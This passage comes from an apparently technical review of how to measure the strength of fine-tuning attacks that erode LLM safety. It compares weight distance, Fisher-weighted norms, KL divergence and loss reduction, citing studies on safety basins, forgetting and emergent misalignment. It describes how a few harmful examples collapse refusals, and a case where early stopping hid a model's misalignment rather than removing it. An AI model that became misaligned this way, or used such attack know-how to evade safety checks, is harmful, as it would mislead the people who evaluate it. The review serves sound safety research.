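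Real fine-tuning fell between the two extremes. The researchers took three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, rescaled the weight change from each to the same length, and measured the model's behavior along each direction. The direction of an official update behaved much like a random one, while that of a run on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had a narrower and sharper basin. Along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful requests, refusals collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. The rescaled points lie on straight lines through the weights, and an actual training run need not pass through them. Still, they show that changes of equal L2 norm to the same model can do very different amounts of damage.

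Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found a similar result for Llama-2-7B. They defined an alignment direction as the difference between the safety-trained weights and those of an unaligned version, and found harmful directions by fine-tuning on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The model stayed safe under much larger weight changes along the alignment direction than along the harmful ones. They call the region where it stays safe a narrow safety basin.

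Their explanation is less convincing than the measurement. They stress that harmful directions are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006 (89.96 degrees). But this can't be what makes a movement dangerous, because the random directions they drew were also nearly perpendicular, at 89.5 degrees, and random movement is mostly harmless.

Yang and colleagues built a defence on this idea by penalising movement away from the alignment direction during training on data that was 10% harmful. The share of harmful answers fell from 17.6% to 4.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the intended task. With the better version of Lisa, an earlier defence that limits how far the weights drift, the share was 16.8%. The two methods differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with direction mattering more than distance.

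The amount of training is also a poor guide to when a model leaves the basin. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs (passes through the data), and it then complied with more than 95% of harmful requests. When they added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs, the model processed four times as many examples in total but stayed inside the basin and complied with 0.2% of harmful requests.

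### Does safety have directions of its own?

If safety depended on a small set of directions that affected nothing else, an experimenter could measure movement in those directions alone. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one.

The researchers took the change that alignment training had made to each model and ranked its directions by how much of the change they accounted for. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture, and kept only the part of each new change that lay in the top-ranked directions. For comparison, they also kept the part that lay in an equal number of random directions. The two parts had about the same L2 norm, but the part in the top-ranked directions generally raised mathematics scores more after training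 on mathematics, and harmfulness more after training on harmful answers.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture, which was 20% harmful, raised its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the change in the top quarter of directions gave a score of 1.56, and keeping only the part in a random quarter gave 1.40. This gap was smaller in the 3-billion-weight Qwen model and almost absent in the 1.5-billion-weight one.

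When Ponkshe and colleagues also removed the top-ranked directions from the mixed fine-tunes, harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. They then compared the main directions of different changes in the aligned models and found that harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematics fine-tuning and less with alignment training. They conclude that the influential directions serve learning in general.

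This rules out a simple safety-only distance, at least one built from directions of this kind. Movement could still be weighted by sensitivity, since a direction can matter greatly for both safety and mathematics.

### A theory of why safety fails suddenly

Springer and colleagues use the Fisher approximation to explain how harmless training data can damage safety. If safety is sensitive to only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can change, a change made for an unrelated purpose should miss nearly all of those few. They propose that training may at first miss the sensitive directions and then curve towards them.

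They define alignment as the average log-probability a model gives to ideal answers for some skill, such as refusing harmful requests. For simplicity they assume that the original model already gives those answers with exactly the right probabilities, although an appendix weakens this. The loss of alignment then equals forward KL on the prompts for that skill. They also treat training as smooth, continuous movement downhill, without the separate batches and adaptive step sizes of real fine-tuning. The theory then needs three conditions:

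1. Sensitivity is concentrated: a few eigenvalues of F are large and the rest are close to zero.
2. The first training steps move almost entirely outside the sensitive directions.
3. The training loss curves in such a way that the path bends into them.

Early in training, the L2 distance from the original weights grows in proportion to time t. The bend in the path adds movement in the sensitive directions in proportion to t². KL grows with the square of that movement, so alignment loss initially grows with the fourth power of training time, and doubling a short run would multiply the loss by 16. If training moved the weights in the sensitive directions from the first step, the loss would grow with t², and doubling the run would multiply it by 4. The L2 distance roughly doubles in both cases.

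The published proof does not quite establish this result, because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1). A tighter argument might remove the cubic term if the first steps avoided the sensitive directions entirely, because a cubic term along a direction with no curvature would make KL negative on one side of the starting point, which is impossible. Springer and colleagues do not make this argument, and their second condition allows a small initial overlap with those directions, which would dominate at the very start.

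Their main derivation also assumes that the sensitive directions stay as they were in the original model, though an appendix gives a correction. Some evidence from Bach and colleagues supports this assumption for harmful content. After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B, the curvature of its loss had changed by 1.5% on harmful text and 20% on general text. But they examined only small steps in two directions.

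Springer and colleagues tested the first condition and a related prediction. For the first condition, they computed a gradient for each of 100 safe answers, compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. Their method guarantees some of this concentration, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. The steep decline among those 100 is better evidence for the condition.

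They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, δᵀFδ on the compressed numbers, for each. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data had higher overlap scores than the benign datasets and generally did more harm. But a set of 100 general instructions, which other researchers had selected for its tendency to break safety, raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5 without having an unusually high overlap score. A benign set of 100 school mathematics problems also raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice.

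Nobody has yet tested the fourth-power law itself. Springer and colleagues did not track alignment loss over training time, and they say computing the curvature in the third condition would take too much compute to be practical. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship between overlap and harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original model's F does not capture, or that its restricted form makes the bending stronger. Until someone determines which explanation is right, Fisher-weighted distance is poorly supported as a measure of the strength of LoRA attacks.

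## What does a fall in training loss say about how hard a model was pushed?

Training software records the loss at every step, so loss reduction is the easiest of the three measures to obtain. It needs no reference prompts and no choice of norm. But it measures how much better the model fits the attack's data, rather than how far the model has moved from the original.

### Loss measures distance from the attack data

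Suppose the attack's answers come from a source that produces answer y with probability D(y). As before, P(y) is the original model's probability for that answer and Q(y) is the fine-tuned model's. Training loss is a cross-entropy, the average of −ln Q(y) over the source's answers, and it splits into two parts:

loss = −Σ D(y) ln D(y) + Σ D(y) ln[D(y)/Q(y)] = H(D) + KL(D‖Q)

H(D) is the entropy of the data. Programmers can write the same insecure function in many ways, so even a model that knew all the probabilities could not tell which version comes next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss the same way and notes that the entropy depends only on the task, so training cannot remove it. Training can reduce only KL(D‖Q), the model's divergence from the data.

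The entropy cancels when the experimenter subtracts the loss after the attack from the loss before it:

loss reduction = KL(D‖P) − KL(D‖Q) = Σ D(y) ln[Q(y)/P(y)]

Reverse KL averages the same log-ratio, but over the fine-tuned model's answers instead of the data's. If training made the model match the data exactly, loss reduction would equal reverse KL on the training prompts. Before that point, the two can differ a lot. In the earlier "Sure" example, if every answer in the attack data opens with that word, the loss on the opening falls by 3.91 nats, while reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64.

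A model can also diverge from the original without any change in training loss. Suppose half the answers in the data open with a comment and half with an import statement. The original model opens with a comment 80% of the time and the fine-tuned model 20% of the time. The loss on the opening is 0.92 nats for both models, but the forward KL between them is 0.83 nats.

### Raw reduction, final loss and the share achieved

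An experimenter can report the fall in loss in three ways. The raw reduction is the starting loss minus the final loss. The final loss can also be reported alone, without accounting for the starting loss. The share achieved is the raw reduction divided by the largest possible reduction, which is the starting loss minus the floor (the lowest loss the model could reach).

Suppose two models use the same tokenizer, and an attack lowers model A's training loss from 1.40 to 1.00 nats per token and model B's from 1.10 to 0.90. Which model appears to have been pushed harder depends on the version of the measure and the assumed loss floor.

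| Measure | Model A | Model B | Harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reduction | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| Final loss | 1.00 | 0.90 | B |
| Share achieved, floor 0.85 | 73% | 80% | B |
| Share achieved, floor 0.80 | 67% | 67% | equal |
| Share achieved, floor 0.70 | 57% | 50% | A |

Measured by the raw fall in training loss, A was pushed twice as hard as B. But B had less to learn at the start, and with a loss floor of 0.85, it has achieved a larger share of its possible reduction than A has.

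Final loss would rate a model that already wrote insecure code fluently as strongly attacked before training began. Raw reduction in loss gives higher scores to models that start with a high loss on the data, and safety training can raise that starting loss by making harmful answers less likely. The share of the possible reduction achieved corrects for the starting point, but only if the experimenter knows the lowest loss the model could reach.

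A model's earlier training can affect how fast training loss falls, as well as how far. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), researchers reversed the labels marking which of two answers people preferred. Training loss then fell faster in an aligned version of Llama-2-7B than in the base version, although preference training of this kind uses a different loss from cross-entropy.

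### Why the floor is unknown

In principle, the floor on training loss is the entropy of the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain that counting how often each token follows each passage can't reveal this entropy, because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length and almost none recurs often enough. Instead, they trained models from scratch on larger and larger samples of text and watched the loss converge. A trained model's loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy, and the convergence was clearest when the model was restricted to a few preceding tokens. Attack datasets are also small; Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, trained on 5,400 coding examples.

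Another way to estimate the floor is to fit a curve to the losses of many models and read off the level at which it flattens. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues did this for images, video and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). For mathematics, they estimated a floor of 0.28 nats per token from the fit against model size and 0.14 from the fit against computing power, and they thought a training setting might explain the gap. For ordinary language, they could not get a meaningful estimate even from the largest models of the time. In the example above, moving the floor by 0.05 nats would turn B's lead into a tie.

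The floor may also differ between models, because training only the weights the attacker chooses may not let a model fit the data exactly. If a low-rank adapter could never take B's loss below 0.90, then B has achieved 100% of its possible reduction. The practical floor would be lower for a model with more capacity.

### Memorisation and held-out loss

Training loss on a small file can fall close to zero, below the entropy of the source, because a model can memorise the one answer that the file gives for each prompt. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorising a particular dataset from learning the process that produced it. They estimate that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, so a larger model can memorise more of a file and reach a lower training loss.

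*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) shows how quickly this happens. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter with 11.5 million weights on a few hundred mathematics problems. If the estimate of 3.6 bits carried over to adapters, which Morris's experiments did not test, this one could hold about 5 megabytes, easily enough for the solutions. The loss on held-out problems changed course after 200 iterations:

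| Iteration | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

Without the held-out column, the experimenter would think the model was still getting better at the task. But held-out loss is also a poor unit for how hard the model was pushed. It had fallen by 0.55 nats at iteration 200 but by only 0.10 at iteration 1,000, so the longer run would count as the weaker push. A budget of 0.37 nats would also be ambiguous, because the run reaches that reduction twice, once as the loss falls and again as it rises, near iteration 400.

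Held-out loss works better as a check on training loss. The model is learning the task while the two fall together, and it has started to memorise when they separate. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), they separated during the third pass through the data, when held-out loss flattened at about 0.470 and training loss kept falling to 0.290. Training loss also dropped abruptly whenever a new pass through the same examples began. In an attack that uses each example once, the two losses should be close if the software computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights.

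A model's held-out loss can rise without the model getting worse at the task. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models whose held-out loss rose markedly between the first and tenth training passes while their accuracy on test problems held steady. The models had become fixed on particular ways of solving a problem and gave low probability to other valid ones. This distinction between loss and task skill matters for the evidence on misalignment.

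### Misalignment rises as loss falls

Zhang and colleagues compared loss with emergent misalignment most directly. They trained LoRA adapters on two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights each, one general and one specialised for code, and on Microsoft's Phi-4. Four of their datasets contained insecure code or bad advice on finance, medicine or car maintenance. Two more contained real answers to chemistry questions, the most upvoted in one and the most downvoted in the other. Judge models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to unrelated questions on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

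In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in line with the fall in training loss, measured on a logarithmic scale. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 therefore adds about as much misalignment as a fall from 0.5 to 0.25, although the first fall is twice as large. The raw reduction in loss would thus understate the effect of late training. In some runs, such as Phi-4 on risky financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

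Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a different learning schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls, could teach the narrow task with less damage outside it. They trained the general Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others cycled it up and down. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference.

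With 24 test questions, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points. It was about 4 points with 200 general questions and about 2 with 320 questions on harmful topics, so most of the original difference was probably noise. No schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same or lower loss.

This result supports using training loss to compare how hard different runs pushed the same model, since how a run reached a given loss seemed to matter little. But the evidence is limited. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and schedules with the same learning rate tended to end at similar losses, so few pairs of schedules could have revealed a large difference. The correlation between loss and alignment score was also 0.84 on the 320 harmful-topic questions but only 0.51 on the 200 general ones, where loss accounted for about a quarter of the variation between runs.

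### Insecure code: damage after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein's saved checkpoints suggest a different pattern. They measured task progress by the security of the code each model wrote on held-out prompts, not by loss. In each run, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the model's alignment did not differ significantly from that of its secure-code control.

Seven runs ended in significant misalignment:

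| Model and run | Latest checkpoint without significant misalignment | Task progress by then | Misalignment at the end (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | step 8 | 93% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | step 8 | 100% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, run 2 | step 36 | 99% | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | step 24 | 97% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | step 12 | 75% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, run 2 | step 32 | 100% | 1.00 |
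| Llama-3.1-70B, run 2 | step 28 | 87% | 2.06 |

In five of the seven runs behind the 93% average, early stopping would have kept at least 90% of the skill, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend it as a defence.

The second DeepSeek-V3.1 run is the most difficult case for using task progress as a unit of attack strength. Task progress was 100% at step 8, when the experimenters detected no misalignment, and still 100% at the end, when the gap was 4.42 points. An experimenter who set the budget at 100% task progress could pick either checkpoint. Task progress had stopped changing before the damage began, so it could not measure the roughly 35 steps of training that caused it.

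An experiment on GPT-4o shows the same weakness without using checkpoints. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the attack's learning rate to 3% of the default, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance, but the misalignment gap fell by about three quarters, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

The timing is less certain than it looks in the table. A model can be slightly misaligned even when the result is not statistically significant. The search also worked backwards from the end of each run, so one noisy checkpoint late in training could count as safe even if an earlier one had shown damage.

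In a further experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts that told them to be malicious or evil, or that mentioned insecure code. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping had apparently hidden this model's misalignment rather than prevented it. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, behaved more like its version trained on secure code.

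### Medical advice: damage from the first steps

When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. Eleven had at least one checkpoint without significant misalignment, but all such checkpoints were at step 4 or earlier. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no such checkpoint.

Average progress at these checkpoints was 39% for medical advice and 93% for insecure code, but progress was measured differently for the two datasets. For medical advice, it is the share of the run's total fall in training loss, and for insecure code, it is the change in the security score. Loss often falls fastest at the start, and a model may need to improve its predictions considerably before its code becomes reliably insecure. The gap therefore reflects the different measures as well as the different datasets. The small number of training steps before misalignment is better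 evidence that medical advice causes it early.

One likely reason is that bad medical advice resembles the misbehaviour being tested, since some of the alignment questions are about human safety and welfare. Truthfulness fell later in the same runs. Schreiber and Goldstein measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six models lost truthfulness after at least one safe checkpoint, and on average that checkpoint came at 88% of the fall in loss. A loss budget of 60% would therefore often produce a model that is misaligned but still truthful.

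The share of a run's total fall in loss can't serve as a budget for comparing finished models. It uses the run's own final loss in place of the unknown floor, so every finished model ends at 100%. By this measure, models A and B in the earlier example were pushed equally hard because both runs finished.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies find that misalignment on medical advice rises as the loss falls. They appear to conflict on insecure code, where Zhang and colleagues link misalignment to falling loss, while Schreiber and Goldstein find that misalignment appears after the model has learned the task.

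Both can be right if the loss keeps falling after the security score levels off. Suppose a model's probability of writing the insecure version of a line rises from 95% to 99%. The security score hardly changes, but the loss on that choice halves more than twice, from 0.051 to 0.010 nats. Real losses on code would also fall, but by less, because most tokens remain hard to predict.

Small changes in loss near its floor can accompany substantial changes in behaviour. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image models of increasing size to classify images, and found that accuracy still improved with size after the models' loss at predicting images had nearly reached its floor. Loss is therefore an imprecise measure of how hard a model was pushed in that range, because a small measurement error can hide a large difference.

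*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this order of events but suggests a shorter delay. In several tests tracked during training, code vulnerabilities rose above their starting level first, slightly before broad misalignment.

The studies also differ in that Zhang and colleagues compared the final losses of separate runs, while Schreiber and Goldstein followed checkpoints within each run. Across separate runs, a higher learning rate could have independently lowered the loss and increased the damage. An experimenter could settle the question by plotting held-out loss against misalignment at every checkpoint of an insecure-code run. If misalignment climbed between steps 8 and 43 of a run like DeepSeek-V3.1's while the loss stayed flat, loss reduction would fail as a unit of strength for that attack, as task progress does.

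## Which measure best predicts the damage within one model?

The most direct comparison of the measures comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on a new task. Forgetting is a different kind of damage from misalignment, but it is easier to score, and the training that causes it resembles a fine-tuning attack.

### Forgetting under two kinds of training

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on supplied answers, as the attacks described so far do. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward.

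The researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, varying the learning rate and other settings. They measured forgetting by tracking scores on six unrelated benchmarks that covered common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. These scores barely changed as the model improved on the new task under reinforcement learning, but they fell under supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

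Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method.

### A test on a small image network

Reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much computation to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers ran the search on a three-layer image network. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 500 images for each task. In the digit task, any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network on digits alone and recorded how much it forgot about clothing. This gave them about 500 fine-tuned networks for each training method, counting checkpoints.

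They fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate measure and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
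| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| L2 distance between internal activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance between internal activations | 0.52 |
| L1 norm of the weight change (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

Weight distance predicted forgetting poorly because some networks changed a lot without forgetting and others forgot after changing very little. The Fisher-weighted norm also did poorly, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, which the network was forgetting. The norm approximates KL for small changes, and the changes here were probably too large for the approximation to hold.

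Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the number format can distort measurements of weight change. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. They traced this result to a 16-bit format that rounds away very small updates. Models trained with 32-bit numbers performed identically, but all their weights changed. Weight distance is therefore not a safe way to compare runs trained in different formats.

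The comparison left out loss reduction. That measure could not have been used for both methods anyway, because reinforcement learning has no supplied answers from which to compute an ordinary training loss.

### Choosing the labels to control KL

A high R² doesn't prove that KL matters in itself, since something else could drive both KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed KL deliberately, using the freedom in the digit task. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives 40% to the label "4", 30% to "8", 10% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. Training it to answer "0" for every even digit makes it perfectly accurate at a reverse KL of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. Training it to keep its own preferences among the even digits (50% "4", 37.5% "8" and 12.5% "0") also makes it perfectly accurate, but at only ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats. (Forward KL is infinite in both cases, because the odd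 digits end up with zero probability.)

Networks trained on the second kind of label forgot less than all the others, including those trained by reinforcement learning. Two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on the same curve when plotted against KL. At least in this small network, the final output probabilities seem to determine forgetting, and the training method seems to matter only through its effect on them.

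### Weaker evidence from language models

For the language models, the quadratic fit between forward KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates, noting that the errors around the curve average zero. But that is true of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, so it is no evidence that the scatter is only noise. The R² values for the other measures come only from the image network, so they don't show how much worse than KL a weight norm would predict forgetting in a language model.

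Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task's prompts because a language model has too many old tasks to sample. The equivalent in an attack study is KL on the attack's training prompts, so their result doesn't directly apply to KL on neutral or safety prompts.

It also does not show whether a given KL, in nats, comes with as much forgetting in a large model as in a small one. The researchers repeated the supervised chemistry training on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and found that none could reach high accuracy without losing old abilities. But they compared only accuracy on the new and old tasks, and did not plot forgetting against KL for each size.

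Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) checked the relationship on two smaller models in *Retaining by Doing*. They used three training methods: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The new tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game (Countdown). Each cell below gives forward KL, estimated from 100 examples, and then the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

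| Model and new task | Reinforcement learning | Own answers | Larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 2.6 / 1.6 | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 4.1 / 0.3 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 70.6 / −0.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 1.5 / 0.6 | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 0.4 / 0.5 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 |
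| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 34.9 / 0.9 | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 |

In every row, reinforcement learning produced the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six rows, the supervised run with the larger KL forgot less than the other supervised run. Nearly all fine-tuning attacks are supervised, so an attack study has to compare supervised runs with each other, and ranking them by KL gave the wrong order in those four rows. Some of the reversals are small, such as 25.3 versus 24.2 points, and could be noise.

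Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which Chen and colleagues call moderate. This figure is hard to interpret because it pools tasks whose KL values come from different prompts. For the Qwen model, reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 and 0.9 points of forgetting, while training on its own MMLU answers produced a KL of 3.0 and 14.0 points of forgetting. The Countdown KL values are far larger throughout. Longer answers may partly explain this, because values this large must be totals rather than averages per token. Even within one model, then, equal KL on training prompts does not show that attacks using different datasets were equally strong.

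### When the model with the larger KL forgets less

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model's internal workings, appears to directly contradict *RL's Razor*. The researchers trained the same Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. They report that the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than the supervised one, despite having the larger KL divergence from the original.

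They explain this by circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a task. They replace the activity of individual attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) with activity from an altered question, and search for a small set of heads that is enough to change the answer. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The reinforcement-learning model's circuit included about 68% of them, compared with 52% for the supervised model.

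Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the retention tasks, which test old abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so both results could be true of the same pair of models.

The training setup also makes the comparison hard to interpret. According to the methods section, reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the reinforcement learning model had received more training. Yet a chart of training progress starts both models at 100% overlap with the original circuit, which suggests that reinforcement learning started from the original model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues give no KL values, so the size of the difference is unknown, and they tested only one original model.

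KL on old-task prompts has a firmer theoretical link to forgetting than KL on new-task prompts. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in old-task accuracy. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, accuracy can change by at most √(K/2), where K is the total forward KL over an answer, averaged over the old task's prompts.

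The KL divergence on old tasks limits how much a model can have forgotten but doesn't predict how much it has. A model that rewords every answer but reaches the same conclusions has a large KL on those tasks even though it has forgotten nothing. Reinforcement learning may have changed the model in this way in the circuit study.

There is no similar guarantee for KL on the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that it can substitute for KL on old tasks only when the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. When they trained image-and-text models on a sequence of tasks, from medical questions to financial charts, penalising KL on the current task's prompts slowed learning and didn't prevent forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on new prompts should disrupt old abilities. Their result is empirical, and it may not hold when the attack data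 is unlike the tasks used to test for damage.

### Two meanings of "forward" and "reverse"

*Retaining by Doing* also explains forgetting in terms of forward and reverse KL, but Chen and colleagues use those terms for divergence between the model in training and the optimal model for the task. Attack strength concerns divergence from the original model, so their explanation is not advice on how to measure an attack.

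Supervised fine-tuning reduces KL(optimal‖trained) because it raises the probability of the supplied answers, while reinforcement learning reduces KL(trained‖optimal). Supervised fine-tuning is usually expected to cause less forgetting, since a model that minimises KL(optimal‖trained) must give some probability to everything the optimal model might do.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with bell curves, where the optimal distribution had one peak for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model in training was a single bell curve, the reinforcement-learning direction caused more forgetting, as expected. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new peak, it had lost 70% of its overlap with the old one, compared with 64% under the supervised direction. When the model had two peaks, the result reversed. The model lost 12% of the overlap under the supervised direction,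 while under the reinforcement-learning direction its second peak moved to the new task and its first stayed largely in place. Chen and colleagues consider the two-peak case closer to a real language model. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in the simulation when the new task lay far from the model's starting point.

The optimal model itself differs between the two methods. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is

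optimal probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. At the study's value of 0.05, each correct answer gains a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, over each wrong one. The ratios among correct answers stay as they were, just as in the digit labels that caused the least forgetting. A supervised attacker chooses the answers freely and can demand ones that the original model would almost never write.

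This explains why supervised training tends to move a model further, but it is not a reason to prefer reverse KL for measuring that movement. The only direct evidence here on which measure is better comes from the image network, where forward KL did slightly better (0.96 versus 0.93).

### Does forgetting stand in for misalignment?

There is some reason to think that forgetting and misalignment go together. Developers add safety behaviour late, during post-training, and skills acquired at that stage seem especially easy to lose. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports scores for Qwen2.5-7B before post-training, after it, and after further training on 5,000 invented news articles:

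| Benchmark | Before post-training | After post-training | After training on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Following instructions | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

Training on the news articles erased all of the post-training gain in mathematics and more than half the gain in following instructions. Science scores, which post-training had hardly changed, stayed nearly level. If refusals behaved like these skills, any sufficiently strong fine-tune would weaken them, and a measure that predicts forgetting would also predict how much they weaken.

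Broad misalignment does not follow this pattern. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets and on control versions with harmless answers. They asked the resulting models 24 general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answers were misaligned or incoherent. After fine-tuning on the harmless security advice, incoherent answers rose from 1.1% to 9.6%, but misaligned answers rose only from 0.08% to 0.12%. After fine-tuning on the harmful version, 26.3% of answers were misaligned. A model's general quality can therefore drop noticeably with almost no increase in misalignment.

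Insecure code is a partial exception. The control produced 1.3% misaligned answers and the attack produced 4.0%, so fine-tuning itself could account for up to a third of the misalignment.

Arithmetic also suggests that total KL is a blunt instrument for detecting misalignment. The KL between two models' answers to a prompt splits exactly into two parts:

total KL = KL between the rates of misaligned answers + average KL within the misaligned and the aligned answers

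Take the security attack, which raised the rate from 0.08% to 26.25%. If the rate were the same on every question, the part due to misalignment would be

0.9992 × ln(0.9992/0.7375) + 0.0008 × ln(0.0008/0.2625) ≈ 0.30 nats

Kaczér and colleagues do not report the total divergence. For comparison, ordinary supervised training on instruction following moved Chen's small Qwen model by 47.8, on different prompts. If the total were that large, a large rise in misalignment would account for less than 1% of it, and the rest would be changes in wording, length, format and content unrelated to values.

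If most of the divergence is harmless in this way, KL can still track misalignment during one attack, as long as the harmful share of the divergence stays roughly constant. It will predict misalignment poorly across datasets, where that share varies. The control fine-tunes are the extreme case, because they involve substantial training but almost none of the resulting divergence is harmful.

Harmless changes can also distort the misalignment score itself. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of aligned examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost instantly, but the effect depended largely on differences in response length between the datasets. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch the same models between misaligned and aligned.

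### What happens when training penalises KL

Penalizing KL during fine-tuning can show whether reducing it would reduce misalignment, which correlations can't. Kaczér and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the KL between the fine-tuned and original models. They computed it on the attack's training examples and added it to the training loss with a weight of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to held-out questions on the attack's subject.

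| Attack data | General: no penalty | General: KL penalty | Own subject: no penalty | Own subject: KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
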